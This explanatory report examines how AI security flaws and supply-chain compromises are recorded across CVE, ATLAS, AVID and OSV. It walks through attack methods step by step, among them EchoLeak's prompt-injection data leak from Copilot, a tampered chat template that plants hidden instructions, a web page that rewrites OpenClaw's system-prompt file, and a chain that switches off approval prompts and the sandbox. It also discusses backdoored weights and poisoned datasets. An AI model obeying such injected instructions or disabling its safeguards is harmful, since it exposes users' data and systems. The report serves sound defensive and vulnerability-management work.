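NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues in detail against giving models their own records. In NVIDIA's view, a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework loads it and an application sends it input. Most proposed CVEs for models therefore describe something other than a vulnerability in the model. Some concern the surrounding software, such as an application that handles user sessions insecurely. Others concern tampered weights or poisoned datasets, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply-chain checks. The rest concern statistical behaviour, such as memorising data, that is common to models in general.

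NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE:

1. Has the model failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

It expects the answer to both questions to almost always be no. If all models are vulnerable to extraction or adversarial inputs, a CVE for one model gives its users no new information.

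NVIDIA supports this with an analogy to *blind SQL injection*, an attack on websites that carelessly insert a visitor's text into their database queries. The visitor can then run a long series of yes-or-no queries and extract a secret one bit at a time. The database runs every query correctly. The flaw is in the website, which shouldn't have let a visitor write queries. In the same way, NVIDIA argues, a model under attack performs inference as designed while the application around it fails to control access or detect malicious queries.

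The company applies this reasoning to several attacks. Model extraction usually depends on unlimited queries or overly detailed outputs, so the service should limit the number of queries and the detail of outputs. A jailbreak succeeds because the application didn't detect or limit the hostile prompt. If loading a model runs malicious code, the CVE belongs to the framework or file format that allowed it.

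NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that someone has deliberately backdoored by poisoning the training data. The backdoor is reproducible and specific to those weights, so an identifier might help users avoid them. NVIDIA still thinks checks on where data and models come from will often work better.

NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it publishes models, but it also makes the kind of software to which it would assign CVEs. Keller's *No CVE, no problem?* mentions that recent flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs models for other applications, received ordinary CVE records and patches.

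The argument is convincing for flaws that an application can fix. GitLab and Amazon both gave users a version to install. A record stating that a particular language model is open to prompt injection would have given those users nothing to do. The analogy is weaker for prompt injection as a general problem. A website can send a visitor's text to the database separately from the query, so the database doesn't treat the text as a command. A language model offers no equally reliable separation. An application can limit what a hijacked model can do, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore every malicious instruction.

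The CVE rules contain a test that bears on this difference, for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's function or specification. If the function can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE; otherwise, a single CVE covers the shared problem. SQL databases clearly belong to the first case. If no application can safely let a language model read untrusted text, prompt injection arguably belongs to the second, and the CVE would describe the model's function itself. A CNA that isn't sure which case applies should give each known vulnerable product a separate identifier, which in practice produces the kind of records NVIDIA wants.

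NVIDIA's remedies also depend on someone controlling access to the model. A person who downloads open weights can query the model without limit, with no application monitoring the queries. If those weights contain a patient's medical notes, the developer can only withdraw that release and train a replacement. Users of the release would benefit from an identifier, which suggests that the answer to NVIDIA's second question is yes. NVIDIA lists differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence a result, as a system-level remedy. But developers usually apply it during training, so at least some of the repair has to happen inside the model.

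### The case that model flaws go untracked

In *Position: Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that attempts to adapt existing reporting methods to AI security are "doomed to fail". They give two main reasons why ordinary cybersecurity methods don't fit.

The first objection is secrecy. A researcher who reports a flaw in ordinary software can usually share the relevant code, even when the software is proprietary. An attack on AI works through the data and the model, which companies often keep confidential, so other people struggle to reproduce the attack or check whether a reported flaw is real. The objection has less force for open-weight models, which anyone can test, although their developers may still keep the training data secret.

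The second is that attacks on AI generally don't depend on a particular model. An evasion attack, for example, may work on any model that takes external inputs. CVE and CWE work best with well-defined flaws, and the flaw this attack exploits has no obvious owner to fix it.

NVIDIA accepts the same fact but concludes that CVEs for individual models are pointless, while Bieringer and colleagues conclude that AI needs a different kind of report. They also disagree about what counts as a security failure. Bieringer and colleagues class evasion as an attack on a model's integrity and model theft as an attack on its confidentiality, whereas NVIDIA holds that the model is working as it should and the application has failed to protect it.

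Reports of AI incidents don't fill the gap either. Bieringer and colleagues examined the OECD's common format for these reports, which has 29 fields on matters such as who was harmed and how. None covers the attacker or their ability to exploit a weakness. A security team could learn from such a report that an attack had happened, but not how to look for the same flaw in its own system.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) is more hopeful about CVE. The security company, which employs one of the *Mind the Gap* authors, wants to extend the programme to backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It argues that CVE has covered vulnerabilities but not malicious components, which leaves defenders unaware of some threats. Extending a system that security teams already use would also be faster than persuading them to adopt a new one.

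Palo Alto Networks overstates the exclusion. The rules already let a CNA assign a CVE to a product that someone has made malicious, and a tampered model could be such a product. But the rule is optional, so one CNA could accept a backdoored model and another could refuse a nearly identical one. The rules also leave unclear whether a dataset counts as a product. A firmer rule on both points would meet much of the company's demand and be consistent with NVIDIA's exception.

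That would still leave the flaws that many models share. NVIDIA is right that a separate CVE for each model would mostly repeat that the attack exists, which ATLAS already records. But models differ in how easily an attack succeeds, and a buyer choosing between two models would want to know the difference. A CVE record has no good place for that measurement, whereas an AVID report does, though AVID's coverage is still small. For now, as Keller points out, researchers publish their findings in scattered blogs and advisories under different names, and scanners have nothing to search for.

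### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE Program has been trying to settle these questions since August 2024, when it formed a working group of AI and vulnerability specialists, according to Keller. In early January 2025 the group was drafting a document on the programme's position. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, planned to use the document to guide CNAs once members agreed.

Agreement was hard to find, and in a progress report later that month the CVE Program (2025) described the results of the group's survey on AI-related vulnerabilities as "surprisingly mixed". The group was still working on basic terms, such as the difference between a model and a system. It published a blog post on 18 February and asked CNAs and other AI groups for comments. According to the CVE Board's minutes for the next day, the parallel working group at CWE had given feedback on the post. That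 group was also writing and revising AI-related weakness types, which help inform CVE records.

According to Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, one of the group's early conclusions is that a prompt injection can get a CVE if it produces a classic security weakness, such as the exposure of personal data, but generally should not if it is essentially a detection bypass. This closely follows the existing rules and explains why the GitLab flaw has a record, since the attacker could read a private issue.

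The distinction is less clear for a chatbot that reveals its system prompt. The developer meant to hide the text, but it may contain nothing sensitive. VulnCheck still assigned a CVE to the monitoring product REMS for a system prompt leak.

By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It focused on prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. When presenting it to the CVE Board, the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The Board asked for precise guidance on how to tell a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit. Members had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

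The CVE Program does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. After a workshop for CNAs in autumn 2025, the CVE Board noted that the next one should cover AI-related vulnerabilities in more depth. More than 700 people registered for the programme's online forum on AI in July 2026, which was about the large number of flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. The CVE Program (2026) presented the forum as a chance to listen, with no policy to announce. CNAs therefore still have to decide AI cases under the general rules.

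### What vendors do

A vendor is often the CNA for its own products, so its policy can matter more than the general rules. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content from its CVE policy, and asks people to report them through separate safety channels. It assigns CVEs for important, exploitable flaws that outsiders report in software it distributes, such as an app that customers install, but generally not for flaws on its own servers.

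Server-side flaws can be left out for a practical reason: OpenAI can repair its own servers, so a CVE would not lead customers to install anything. But customers may want to know that a flaw could have exposed their data. The exclusion also fits poorly with the rule against deciding on the type of technology alone, which names cloud services as an example. OpenAI's word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and if a flaw is already public, a Root can still direct another CNA to assign an identifier.

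Microsoft chose differently with EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is a cloud assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The attack resembles the theft of the password-reset link from the imaginary mail assistant, but had to get past several defences:

1. The attacker emailed an employee instructions that were worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
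2. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material.
3. The instructions led Copilot to put some of that material into the web address of an image, written in a form that Microsoft's link filter missed.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, through a Microsoft service that it trusted, and so sent the material to the attacker.

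The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but it still published the CVE in June 2025, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Without the leak of company data, getting past the prompt-injection filter would probably not have earned EchoLeak a CVE. Microsoft could close the leak in the application without making the model immune to injected instructions, which supports NVIDIA's view that the record belongs to the application rather than the model. Whether a flaw gets a CVE also depends on the vendor. Under OpenAI's policy, a similar server-side flaw in ChatGPT would generally not get one, so comparing the two companies' CVE counts would be a poor way to judge whose assistant is safer.

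The CVE Program tags records "exclusively-hosted-service" when every known affected product exists only as a hosted service. Administrators can use the tag to separate records like EchoLeak's from those for flaws that require a software update.

#### A study of 264 vendors

Someone usually has to report a flaw before it can get a record. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle such reports. They took the vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. Ninety-six vendors, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The share without one was 68% among data science and machine-learning platforms, compared with 8% among model providers.

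Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues recorded which flaws those policies accepted and which they ruled out:

| Flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Inference attacks on training data | 5 | 4 | 80% |
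| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The percentages leave out every vendor that didn't mention the flaw, so they are easy to misread. Of 264 vendors, three explicitly accepted reports of jailbreaks and ten explicitly accepted reports of prompt injection. Some of the others might accept such reports under a general policy. Each row also covers so few policies that a change by one vendor could move the percentage considerably.

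Acceptance here means that the vendor wants to receive the report and will sometimes pay for it, not that it will issue a CVE. Model extraction has the highest share in the table, probably because it threatens the vendor's own property, yet NVIDIA sees no reason to issue a CVE for the model in that case.

Vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws resemble NVIDIA's. Eight vendors saw no demonstrable impact on security, and seven considered the behaviour expected. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete fix might not be feasible. Five vendors objected that testers couldn't reproduce the flaws reliably, and two objected that the flaws couldn't be patched. These may be sensible reasons not to pay a reward, but a flaw without a patch can still get a CVE.

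Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these vendors. The policies and academic research mostly addressed technical flaws, while most of the incidents concerned the safety of what the AI produced. A large share of the failures that become public are therefore the kind that vendors most often exclude and that are least likely to receive a CVE.

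## How is a weakness in the AI supply chain recorded?

Companies rarely build every part of an AI system themselves. The company behind the imaginary mail assistant might download an open-weight model, train it further on a public dataset, and run it with open-source packages inside a ready-made container (an application bundled with everything it needs to run). It might also rent graphics processors and connect the assistant to someone else's tool for sending email. These parts make up the assistant's AI supply chain.

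A part can be unsafe because its developers made a mistake or because an attacker tampered with it before the company installed it. CVE and the NVD record mistakes well if the part has a name and a version number. They are less suited to tampering, which security teams look for in separate lists of malicious packages. ATLAS describes how attackers tamper with parts and get victims to run them.

### Supply-chain techniques in ATLAS

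ATLAS has one main technique for tampering, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010). An adversary who uses it gets into a system through a component that the victim takes from someone else. In release 2026.07, MITRE divides the technique into six sub-techniques:

| Sub-technique | What the adversary does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (AML.T0010.000) | Disrupts or tampers with the supply of AI chips and devices | Feasible |
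| AI Software (AML.T0010.001) | Takes over a genuine package, or publishes a malicious one under a name that people are likely to install | Realized |
| Data (AML.T0010.002) | Poisons a dataset, hides malware in it or corrupts its labels | Realized |
| Model (AML.T0010.003) | Adds malware or hidden behaviour to a model that others download | Realized |
| Container Registry (AML.T0010.004) | Replaces a stored container image with a malicious one of the same name | Demonstrated |
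| AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005) | Supplies a tool with malicious instructions, code or replies | Realized |

Four of the six are rated Realized, but some of these ratings cover quite different attacks. The rating for data doesn't show whether criminals have poisoned a training set or only hidden ordinary malware in a download. Similarly, the rating for models could be based only on files containing malware, without any real case of backdoored weights.

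A malicious component does no harm until someone uses it. MITRE covers that step under a separate technique, User Execution (AML.T0011), with sub-techniques for malicious packages, poisoned agent tools and unsafe AI artifacts. An analyst would therefore need at least two entries to describe an attack through a hijacked package, one for delivering the package and one for getting it to run.

### Why opening a model file can run code

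A program that trains a model holds it in memory as a set of linked objects, mostly large tables of numbers. To save the model, the program *serializes* it, turning the objects into a sequence of bytes. Another program later rebuilds the objects from those bytes.

PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, has traditionally saved models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects. One instruction can make Python import a function by name, and another can make it call that function. Programmers need these instructions to save unusual objects, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run as soon as someone loads the file, before the model has received any input.

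PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* calls this kind of loading "inherently unsafe" and mentions an intern at ByteDance who attacked large computing clusters. PyTorch's developers created a safer mode, `weights_only=True`, which restricts what a file can make Python do. They warned users from version 2.4 onwards and made it the default in version 2.6, although the change broke some existing programs.

A program can use pickle safely if it opens only trusted files. Under the CVE Program's test for shared functions, each product that opens untrusted files carelessly should therefore get its own record. One such product is PyTorch Lightning, a framework that simplifies training with PyTorch. OSV's *CVE-2026-31221* covers versions up to 2.6.0, which loaded saved models without turning on the safer mode. (OSV, short for Open Source Vulnerabilities, is a database for open-source packages that Google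 runs.)

#### CVE-2025-32434, from flaw to fix

The researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run commands even when a user had turned on the safer mode. PyTorch's documentation had described this mode as safe, so the flaw affected people who had followed the official advice.

The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-32434. The GitHub advisory in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected and classifies the weakness as CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. The PyTorch Foundation had announced version 2.6 by early February 2025, but the advisory and the CVE record did not appear until 18 April. Users who updated promptly were already protected from the flaw by then, but anyone who checked the databases in March would have found no warning of it.

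Some users could not easily update. On the PyTorch developers' forum, a user of version 2.1.2 asked whether copying a single change from the newer code would be enough. That change stopped the safer mode from passing a file to a second loader. If a company fixes an old version this way, a scanner that checks only the version number will still report the flaw.

The flaw also undid a fix in vLLM, a program for running language models. vLLM's developers had dealt with an earlier flaw involving malicious model files, recorded as CVE-2025-24357, by turning on PyTorch's safer mode. According to the advisory in Averlon's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, and vLLM installed version 2.5.1 by default. An administrator who had read only the first vLLM record would have thought the problem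 was solved.

Researchers have since found other ways around the safer mode. A bug report from the Linux distribution Debian covers CVE-2026-24747, a flaw through which a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code until PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-58659 Detail* describes a similar problem in PyTorch Lightning up to version 2.6.5, which imported and ran modules named by an attacker in the file.

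These records all concern the software that opens a model file. A scanner can use them to report that a computer has an old version of PyTorch, but not to check whether a downloaded model contains hidden commands. A security team needs a tool that inspects the model file to do that.

Some models also come with Python code that the user's program has to run. The program is meant to run this code with the user's permission, so running it after the user has refused is a flaw. AI Security Platform's *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2026-27893, in which two of vLLM's files ignored a user's setting against running code from untrusted sources. The developers fixed them in version 0.18.0. PyTorch tightened a similar feature in version 2.11, which asks for confirmation before running code from a repository that isn't on its trusted list. Earlier versions only displayed a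 warning.

#### Harm without a software flaw

A model download can also do harm without running any commands on the victim's computer. Developers often distribute a model with a *chat template*, a short script that arranges the developer's instructions, the user's messages and earlier replies into the text that the model reads. Suppose an attacker republishes a popular model with an altered template. Whenever a user mentions an invoice, the template adds a hidden instruction to recommend the attacker's bank account. The attacker hasn't changed the weights, and the program that runs the model processes the template as intended.

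ATLAS covers this attack under Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000), an entry that MITRE last revised on 31 July 2026. By its definition, an attacker doesn't need to exploit a software vulnerability and can instead change a model's output, its safety behaviour or an agent's actions through features that the software deliberately supports. The victim may not notice, because the model otherwise works as expected.

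It's harder to see what a CVE record for the altered template would cover. The program that runs the model has no flaw to fix, and the original developer published a clean model. That leaves the attacker's copy, and a CNA would decide whether to assign it a CVE.

### The PyTorch Lightning compromise

PyTorch Lightning also has a CVE record for malicious code. On 30 April 2026, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of lightning, the project's main package, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, explains what these versions did in *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026).

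The framework still worked normally. But when a program imported the package, hidden code started in the background, downloaded software for running JavaScript and used it to launch a credential stealer. The stealer looked for keys to GitHub, cloud services and npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. It could then use the stolen keys to plant files in the victim's code repositories. It signed these changes as "claude" to make them look like the work of Anthropic's coding agent. The package had almost 8 million downloads a month.

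A compromised package needs a different remedy from a flaw. For CVE-2025-32434, users install a newer version of PyTorch. Users of lightning had to go back to version 2.6.1, released in January. They also had to assume that the attackers already had their credentials, so the project's advisory told them to replace every exposed key and rebuild the affected computers.

Advisory forms are designed for flaws and are a poor fit for compromised packages. Lightning AI, the company behind PyTorch Lightning, published its own advisory that day, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPI Package Versions* (2026). It gave the older 2.6.1 as the "patched" version and marked every version from 2.6.2 onwards as affected, so a scanner that followed it literally would also have flagged later, clean versions. The copy of GitHub's advisory in GCVE (2026) lists only the two malicious versions.

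#### Which records it received, and when

The first public warning appeared on the project's GitHub page at 13:13 UTC. Someone, probably an attacker, used the project's automated GitHub account to close it 13 minutes later, then closed three more warnings. OSV's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026) followed at 16:53. The prefix MAL marks an entry from the Open Source Security Foundation's shared list of malicious packages, which is separate from OSV's records of flaws.

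The other public databases took longer. GitHub added the advisory to its own database on 7 May as GHSA-w37p-236h-pfx3. GitHub, which is also a CNA, published CVE-2026-44484 on 14 May, two weeks after the attack. The Python community's advisory database had no entry until 29 June.

Commercial databases had their own identifiers. Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* uses one from the security company Safety, and Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* uses another. Snyk had a third on the day of the attack. A company with several security products could therefore receive several alerts for the same attack under different identifiers.

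#### The wrong package

GitHub's advisory and the CVE record both list pytorch-lightning as the affected package. This is an older package from the same project as lightning, and according to Snyk it was never compromised. Costa also found that the attackers had published new versions only of lightning.

The mistake is easy to make because the project's code repository is also called pytorch-lightning. A person reading the CVE record might take the name to mean the whole project, but GitHub's advisory lists it as a PyPI package, and scanners compare exact package names. A computer with the malicious lightning 2.6.3 would normally also have a clean copy of pytorch-lightning, because lightning depends on it. A scanner that relied on GitHub's advisory would check the clean package and find nothing wrong.

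The error spread to the Python database, whose first entry, reproduced in OSV (2026), also names pytorch-lightning and lists only version 2.6.3. Corgea (2026) links to a second entry in that database, filed under the correct name, lightning. OSV's malicious-package entry and Snyk's entry both had the correct name from the first day. An AVID report imported from the NVD could repeat the error.

#### Fields that suit flaws better than malware

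Several other fields in the CVE Program's record (2026) are misleading. CISA set "Exploitation" to "none" on 15 May, although the package had been stealing credentials two weeks earlier. The field is meant to show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, but this package was itself malicious, so attackers had no flaw in it to exploit.

Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting lightning package* (2026) marks the package as "Attacked" but also shows an EPSS score of 0.06%, the estimated chance that attackers will exploit the vulnerability in the next 30 days. A security team that ranked its work by EPSS or CISA's field would put this package near the bottom of its list.

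The severity score is more useful as a warning, but it doesn't distinguish malware from a mistake. GitHub rated the lightning package the same as the PyTorch flaw on every part of the CVSS 4.0 score, so both score 9.3, or "critical". The weakness type is a better guide. GitHub chose CWE-506, embedded malicious code, which describes the package itself. Red Hat, a software company that added its own assessment, chose CWE-829, which covers products that include code from an untrusted source and so is closer to the position of a company that uses lightning.

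### Agent tools and the Postmark case

AI agents often connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to data and services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools this way. ATLAS has listed compromised agent tools as a separate supply-chain sub-technique since March 2026.

The entry cites a case from September 2025. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a developer using the name phanpak uploaded an npm package called postmark-mcp on 15 September. It imitated a genuine library from the email delivery service Postmark that let agents send emails. Version 1.0.16, released two days later, blind-copied users' emails to the attacker. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found Stealing Emails in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) credits Koi Security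 with the discovery.

OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version of postmark-mcp. It links to no CVE record or GitHub advisory. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) also has no CVE number.

The CVE rules may explain why lightning got a record and postmark-mcp did not. The rules allow a CVE when attackers modify a genuine product, as they did with lightning. Postmark-mcp was the attacker's own package, although it copied someone else's work. The real Postmark had no flaw to report and no package of its own to repair.

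| | PyTorch before 2.6.0 | lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | postmark-mcp from 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A mistake by the developers | Attackers published malicious versions of a genuine package | The publisher made an imitation malicious |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-44484, under the wrong package name | None |
| GitHub advisory | GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6 | GHSA-w37p-236h-pfx3, under the wrong package name | None linked from OSV |
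| OSV malicious-package entry | None | MAL-2026-3201 | MAL-2025-47604 |
| Weakness type | CWE-502 | CWE-506 | CWE-506 |
| Remedy | Install 2.6.0 or later | Return to 2.6.1, replace credentials and rebuild | Stop using it |

Other malicious MCP packages do have GitHub advisories. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) covers an npm package that impersonated a tool for the PostgreSQL database system and sent details of the victim's computer to the package's publisher. OSV created the entry in June 2026 and added information from GitHub's malware advisory in August. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) covers a genuine Postman tool that a self-spreading program compromised in November 2025. Postman is unrelated to Postmark. Searching CVE alone is therefore likely to miss known attacks involving agent tools.

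Even OSV can't cover every agent tool, because it tracks packages by name and version, and some tools run on someone else's server. The operator of such a tool could change what it does between requests, without the user installing anything. ATLAS can describe this attack, but a database entry would have to identify the service and the dates when it was malicious. CVE records for hosted products such as Kiro Web already use dates this way, but someone has to know when the tool changed.

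### Containers and hardware

A container starts from an *image*, a stored copy of its contents. Companies keep images in a registry, and their computers fetch them by name and tag. In the attack that ATLAS describes, an adversary with access to the registry uploads a malicious image under an existing name and tag. Automated systems may then fetch it instead of the original. The malicious image may also include an altered AI model.

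Vulnerability databases deal mainly with flawed software inside an image. Red Hat's addition to the lightning record lists 11 images from its AI products and marks them all as unaffected. This helps customers, who may not know which packages an image contains. Replacing a clean image with a malicious one is harder to record because both can have the same name and tag. To tell them apart, a record would need each image's *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents. If the registry is private, there may be little reason to publish a record.

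Hardware presents a similar problem. CVE can record a design flaw in a chip by giving the model number, but a chip tampered with during delivery has the same model number as an untampered one. MITRE rates attacks on AI hardware only as Feasible, so database maintainers have had little reason to solve it yet.

### Datasets and altered models

Datasets are harder to identify than packages. Some change without a new version number, and others are only lists of web addresses whose contents may change. If an attacker corrupts a private dataset through an outside company that labels the data, only that company and its customer may know that the dataset exists.

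A CNA might not accept a dataset as a product, but an AVID report can name one if it is connected with general-purpose AI. AVID also has a tool that drafts a report from a single web page, as Majumdar explains. This would be useful when a researcher has described a poisoned dataset only in a blog post. People could learn about the dataset from an AVID report, but not which models its data went into.

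Models raise a further difficulty because people copy and change them. Suppose a developer publishes a language model with a backdoor. One user compresses it to run on a laptop, another trains it further on legal documents and a third merges it with a different model. Later, a researcher finds the phrase that triggers the backdoor. A hash of the original file will identify exact copies, but not the three altered models, because their hashes are different. The backdoor may still work in some of them, so somebody has to test each one.

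With ordinary software, a CNA can often list the affected versions and the one that contains the fix. With backdoored weights, the affected models may belong to dozens of unconnected people, some of whom may not say which model they started from. There may also be no patch to install, since removing the backdoor could mean training a replacement. NVIDIA accepts that backdoored weights might deserve a CVE, but an identifier for the original weights would not by itself show users of the altered models whether those models were safe.

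Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) argue in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* that CVE, CWE and the NVD suit static flaws in code and don't account for problems in training data or a model's behaviour. This criticism is fair for datasets and altered models, but it is too broad for the supply chain as a whole, because the PyTorch flaws fit these databases well.

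One proposed format for an AI vulnerability record has 15 fields, including details of the model, the root cause and the affected products. The model details can be difficult to record. In the proposal's worked example, a single record on membership inference lists services from both Google and Amazon, gives "2017" as the version and names Facebook as the model's creator. Extra fields for models would help only if suppliers agreed on how to identify models.

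### Bills of materials and signatures

A *software bill of materials* lists the components in a product, with their versions. After the lightning attack, a company with accurate lists could search them for lightning 2.6.3 and find every affected product. The lists would also show which copies of vLLM came with an old version of PyTorch. They don't show whether a component is safe, so the company has to check them against records of flaws and malware kept by others.

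An *AI bill of materials* extends the list to models and data. The version that Fazelnia and colleagues propose also includes ethical and environmental information. For security, the most useful details in their example are the model's name and version, the model it was built on, the software it needs, the source of its data and the people who labelled it. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, a company could search for models trained on it. If every developer recorded the model they started from, a company could also trace a backdoor through later copies. A single missing entry would interrupt the trace, and a supplier that keeps its training data secret may leave the data fields blank.

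Digital signatures let users check whether a file comes from its supposed publisher and has stayed unchanged since. PyPI also supports *attestations*, signed statements that link a package to the source code and automated process that produced it. These could have exposed the malicious versions of lightning, which, according to Costa, did not go through the project's normal release process. The attackers apparently had valid publishing credentials, so PyPI accepted the files.

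But lightning releases had never come with an attestation. Costa found none on the malicious version 2.6.3 or the clean version 2.6.1, so users could not have taken a missing one as a warning. Torchmetrics, another Lightning AI package, did have one. If the company had also used attestations for lightning, users could have refused any version without one.

Hashes would not have helped anyone who installed a malicious version as soon as it came out. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook explains that a recorded hash can reveal that someone changed a package on its way to the user. But if the attacker uploads the package through the normal route, the user records the hash of the malicious file. The handbook recommends waiting seven days before accepting new versions, which would have kept both malicious releases out. It also recommends automatic checks against OSV, but those work only after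 OSV has an entry for the malicious release.

Signatures have a similar limit for models. A developer can sign a model to prove that nobody has altered its weights since release. If the developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid. Anyone who fine-tunes the model creates a new file, which the original signature does not cover.

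## How does one real attack appear in each catalogue?

In January and February 2026, security researchers demonstrated several ways to take over OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. CVE, ATLAS and AVID all have entries on OpenClaw, but they cover different parts of the problem. Disputes over records add a further difficulty. The developer of Ray, a framework for running AI programs across many computers, disputed a CVE record for a flaw that attackers were already using, and attacks through it were still under way two years later.

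### OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read websites, remember earlier conversations and run commands on the computer. Users add abilities by downloading *skills*, packages of instructions and code, from a public registry. Some records still use the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot.

OpenClaw's *gateway* connects the chat apps to the agent and checks who may use it. The user manages the gateway from a control page in a web browser, which logs in with a secret token. Anyone else who obtains the token can also send commands to the gateway.

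#### The two CVE records

MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes a flaw in the control page. The page would take a gateway address from a link, connect to it and send it the token without asking the user. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and collect the token from anyone who clicked it. MITRE issued the record on 1 February and mapped the flaw to CWE-669, a general type for passing a resource to a part of the system that should not control it.

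The record's one-sentence description ends with the loss of the token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in the company's advisory database, explains that the attacker could then log in to the victim's gateway, loosen its security settings and run commands. It also warns that the attack works even on gateways that accept connections only from the same computer, because the victim's own browser makes the connection. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) has only the short description, so an administrator who didn't follow the links could underestimate the flaw.

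GitHub issued the other record, *Authenticated Command Injection in OpenClaw Docker Execution via PATH Environment Variable* (2026), a day later as CVE-2026-24763. OpenClaw can run the agent's commands inside a container, a *sandbox* meant to keep them away from the rest of the computer. OpenClaw handled one of the settings for those commands unsafely, so a logged-in user who controlled the setting could influence what ran in the container. GitHub mapped the flaw to CWE-78, operating system command injection. Version 2026.1.29 fixed both flaws, and according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026), the developers also wrote tests to stop this one from returning.

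Both flaws score 8.8 under CVSS 3.1, although they have different requirements. An attacker without an account could steal the token if a victim clicked a malicious link. Using the sandbox flaw required an account but no click by a victim. A team that sorted its work by score would therefore have no reason to fix the token flaw first, even though a stranger could send the link to any user.

The records also use different names for the product, OpenClaw in MITRE's and clawdbot in GitHub's, so a search by product name could find one flaw and miss the other.

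#### MITRE's ATLAS investigation

On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four demonstrations from the previous two weeks:

- On 25 January, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control pages open to the internet. Some had no login, and a badly configured proxy let him past the login on others. He could read keys for services such as Slack and Anthropic from an unencrypted settings file. He also got the agent to run commands by chatting with it, and in at least one case this gave him full control of the container.
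- On 26 January, O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" with malicious instructions in one of its files. He used a script to push its download count above 4,000 within an hour. Sixteen users actually ran it in the first eight hours. It only contacted his server and warned them of the danger.
- On 1 February, researchers at DepthFirst showed how a single click on a link could lead to control of the whole computer. This attack used CVE-2026-25253.
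- On 3 February, researchers at HiddenLayer showed that a web page could take over the agent. When a user asked OpenClaw to summarise the page, text on it persuaded the agent to run a script. The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt. From then on, whenever the user greeted the agent, it collected new orders from the researchers' server.

In ATLAS, MITRE splits the four demonstrations into 49 steps. DepthFirst's attack takes nine of them. After preparing a script and a website, the attacker waits for the click, steals the token, connects to the gateway through the victim's browser and logs in. The script then turns off the approval prompt for dangerous commands and the sandbox, and runs commands on the computer.

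None of these nine steps is a prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to fool the language model, because the flaw is in the web page and the gateway. Of the four demonstrations, this is the only one with a CVE. The other three all include a prompt injection, and none of their case studies cites a CVE, although prompt injections can get one, as EchoLeak did.

In its case studies, MITRE labels O'Reilly's chat with the exposed agent as indirect prompt injection, although he typed the prompts himself. The case study on the poisoned skill names OpenClaw as the target, but its steps describe Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the skill. If the same skill works in both agents, a record tied to versions of OpenClaw wouldn't reach everyone at risk.

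#### New techniques and chokepoints

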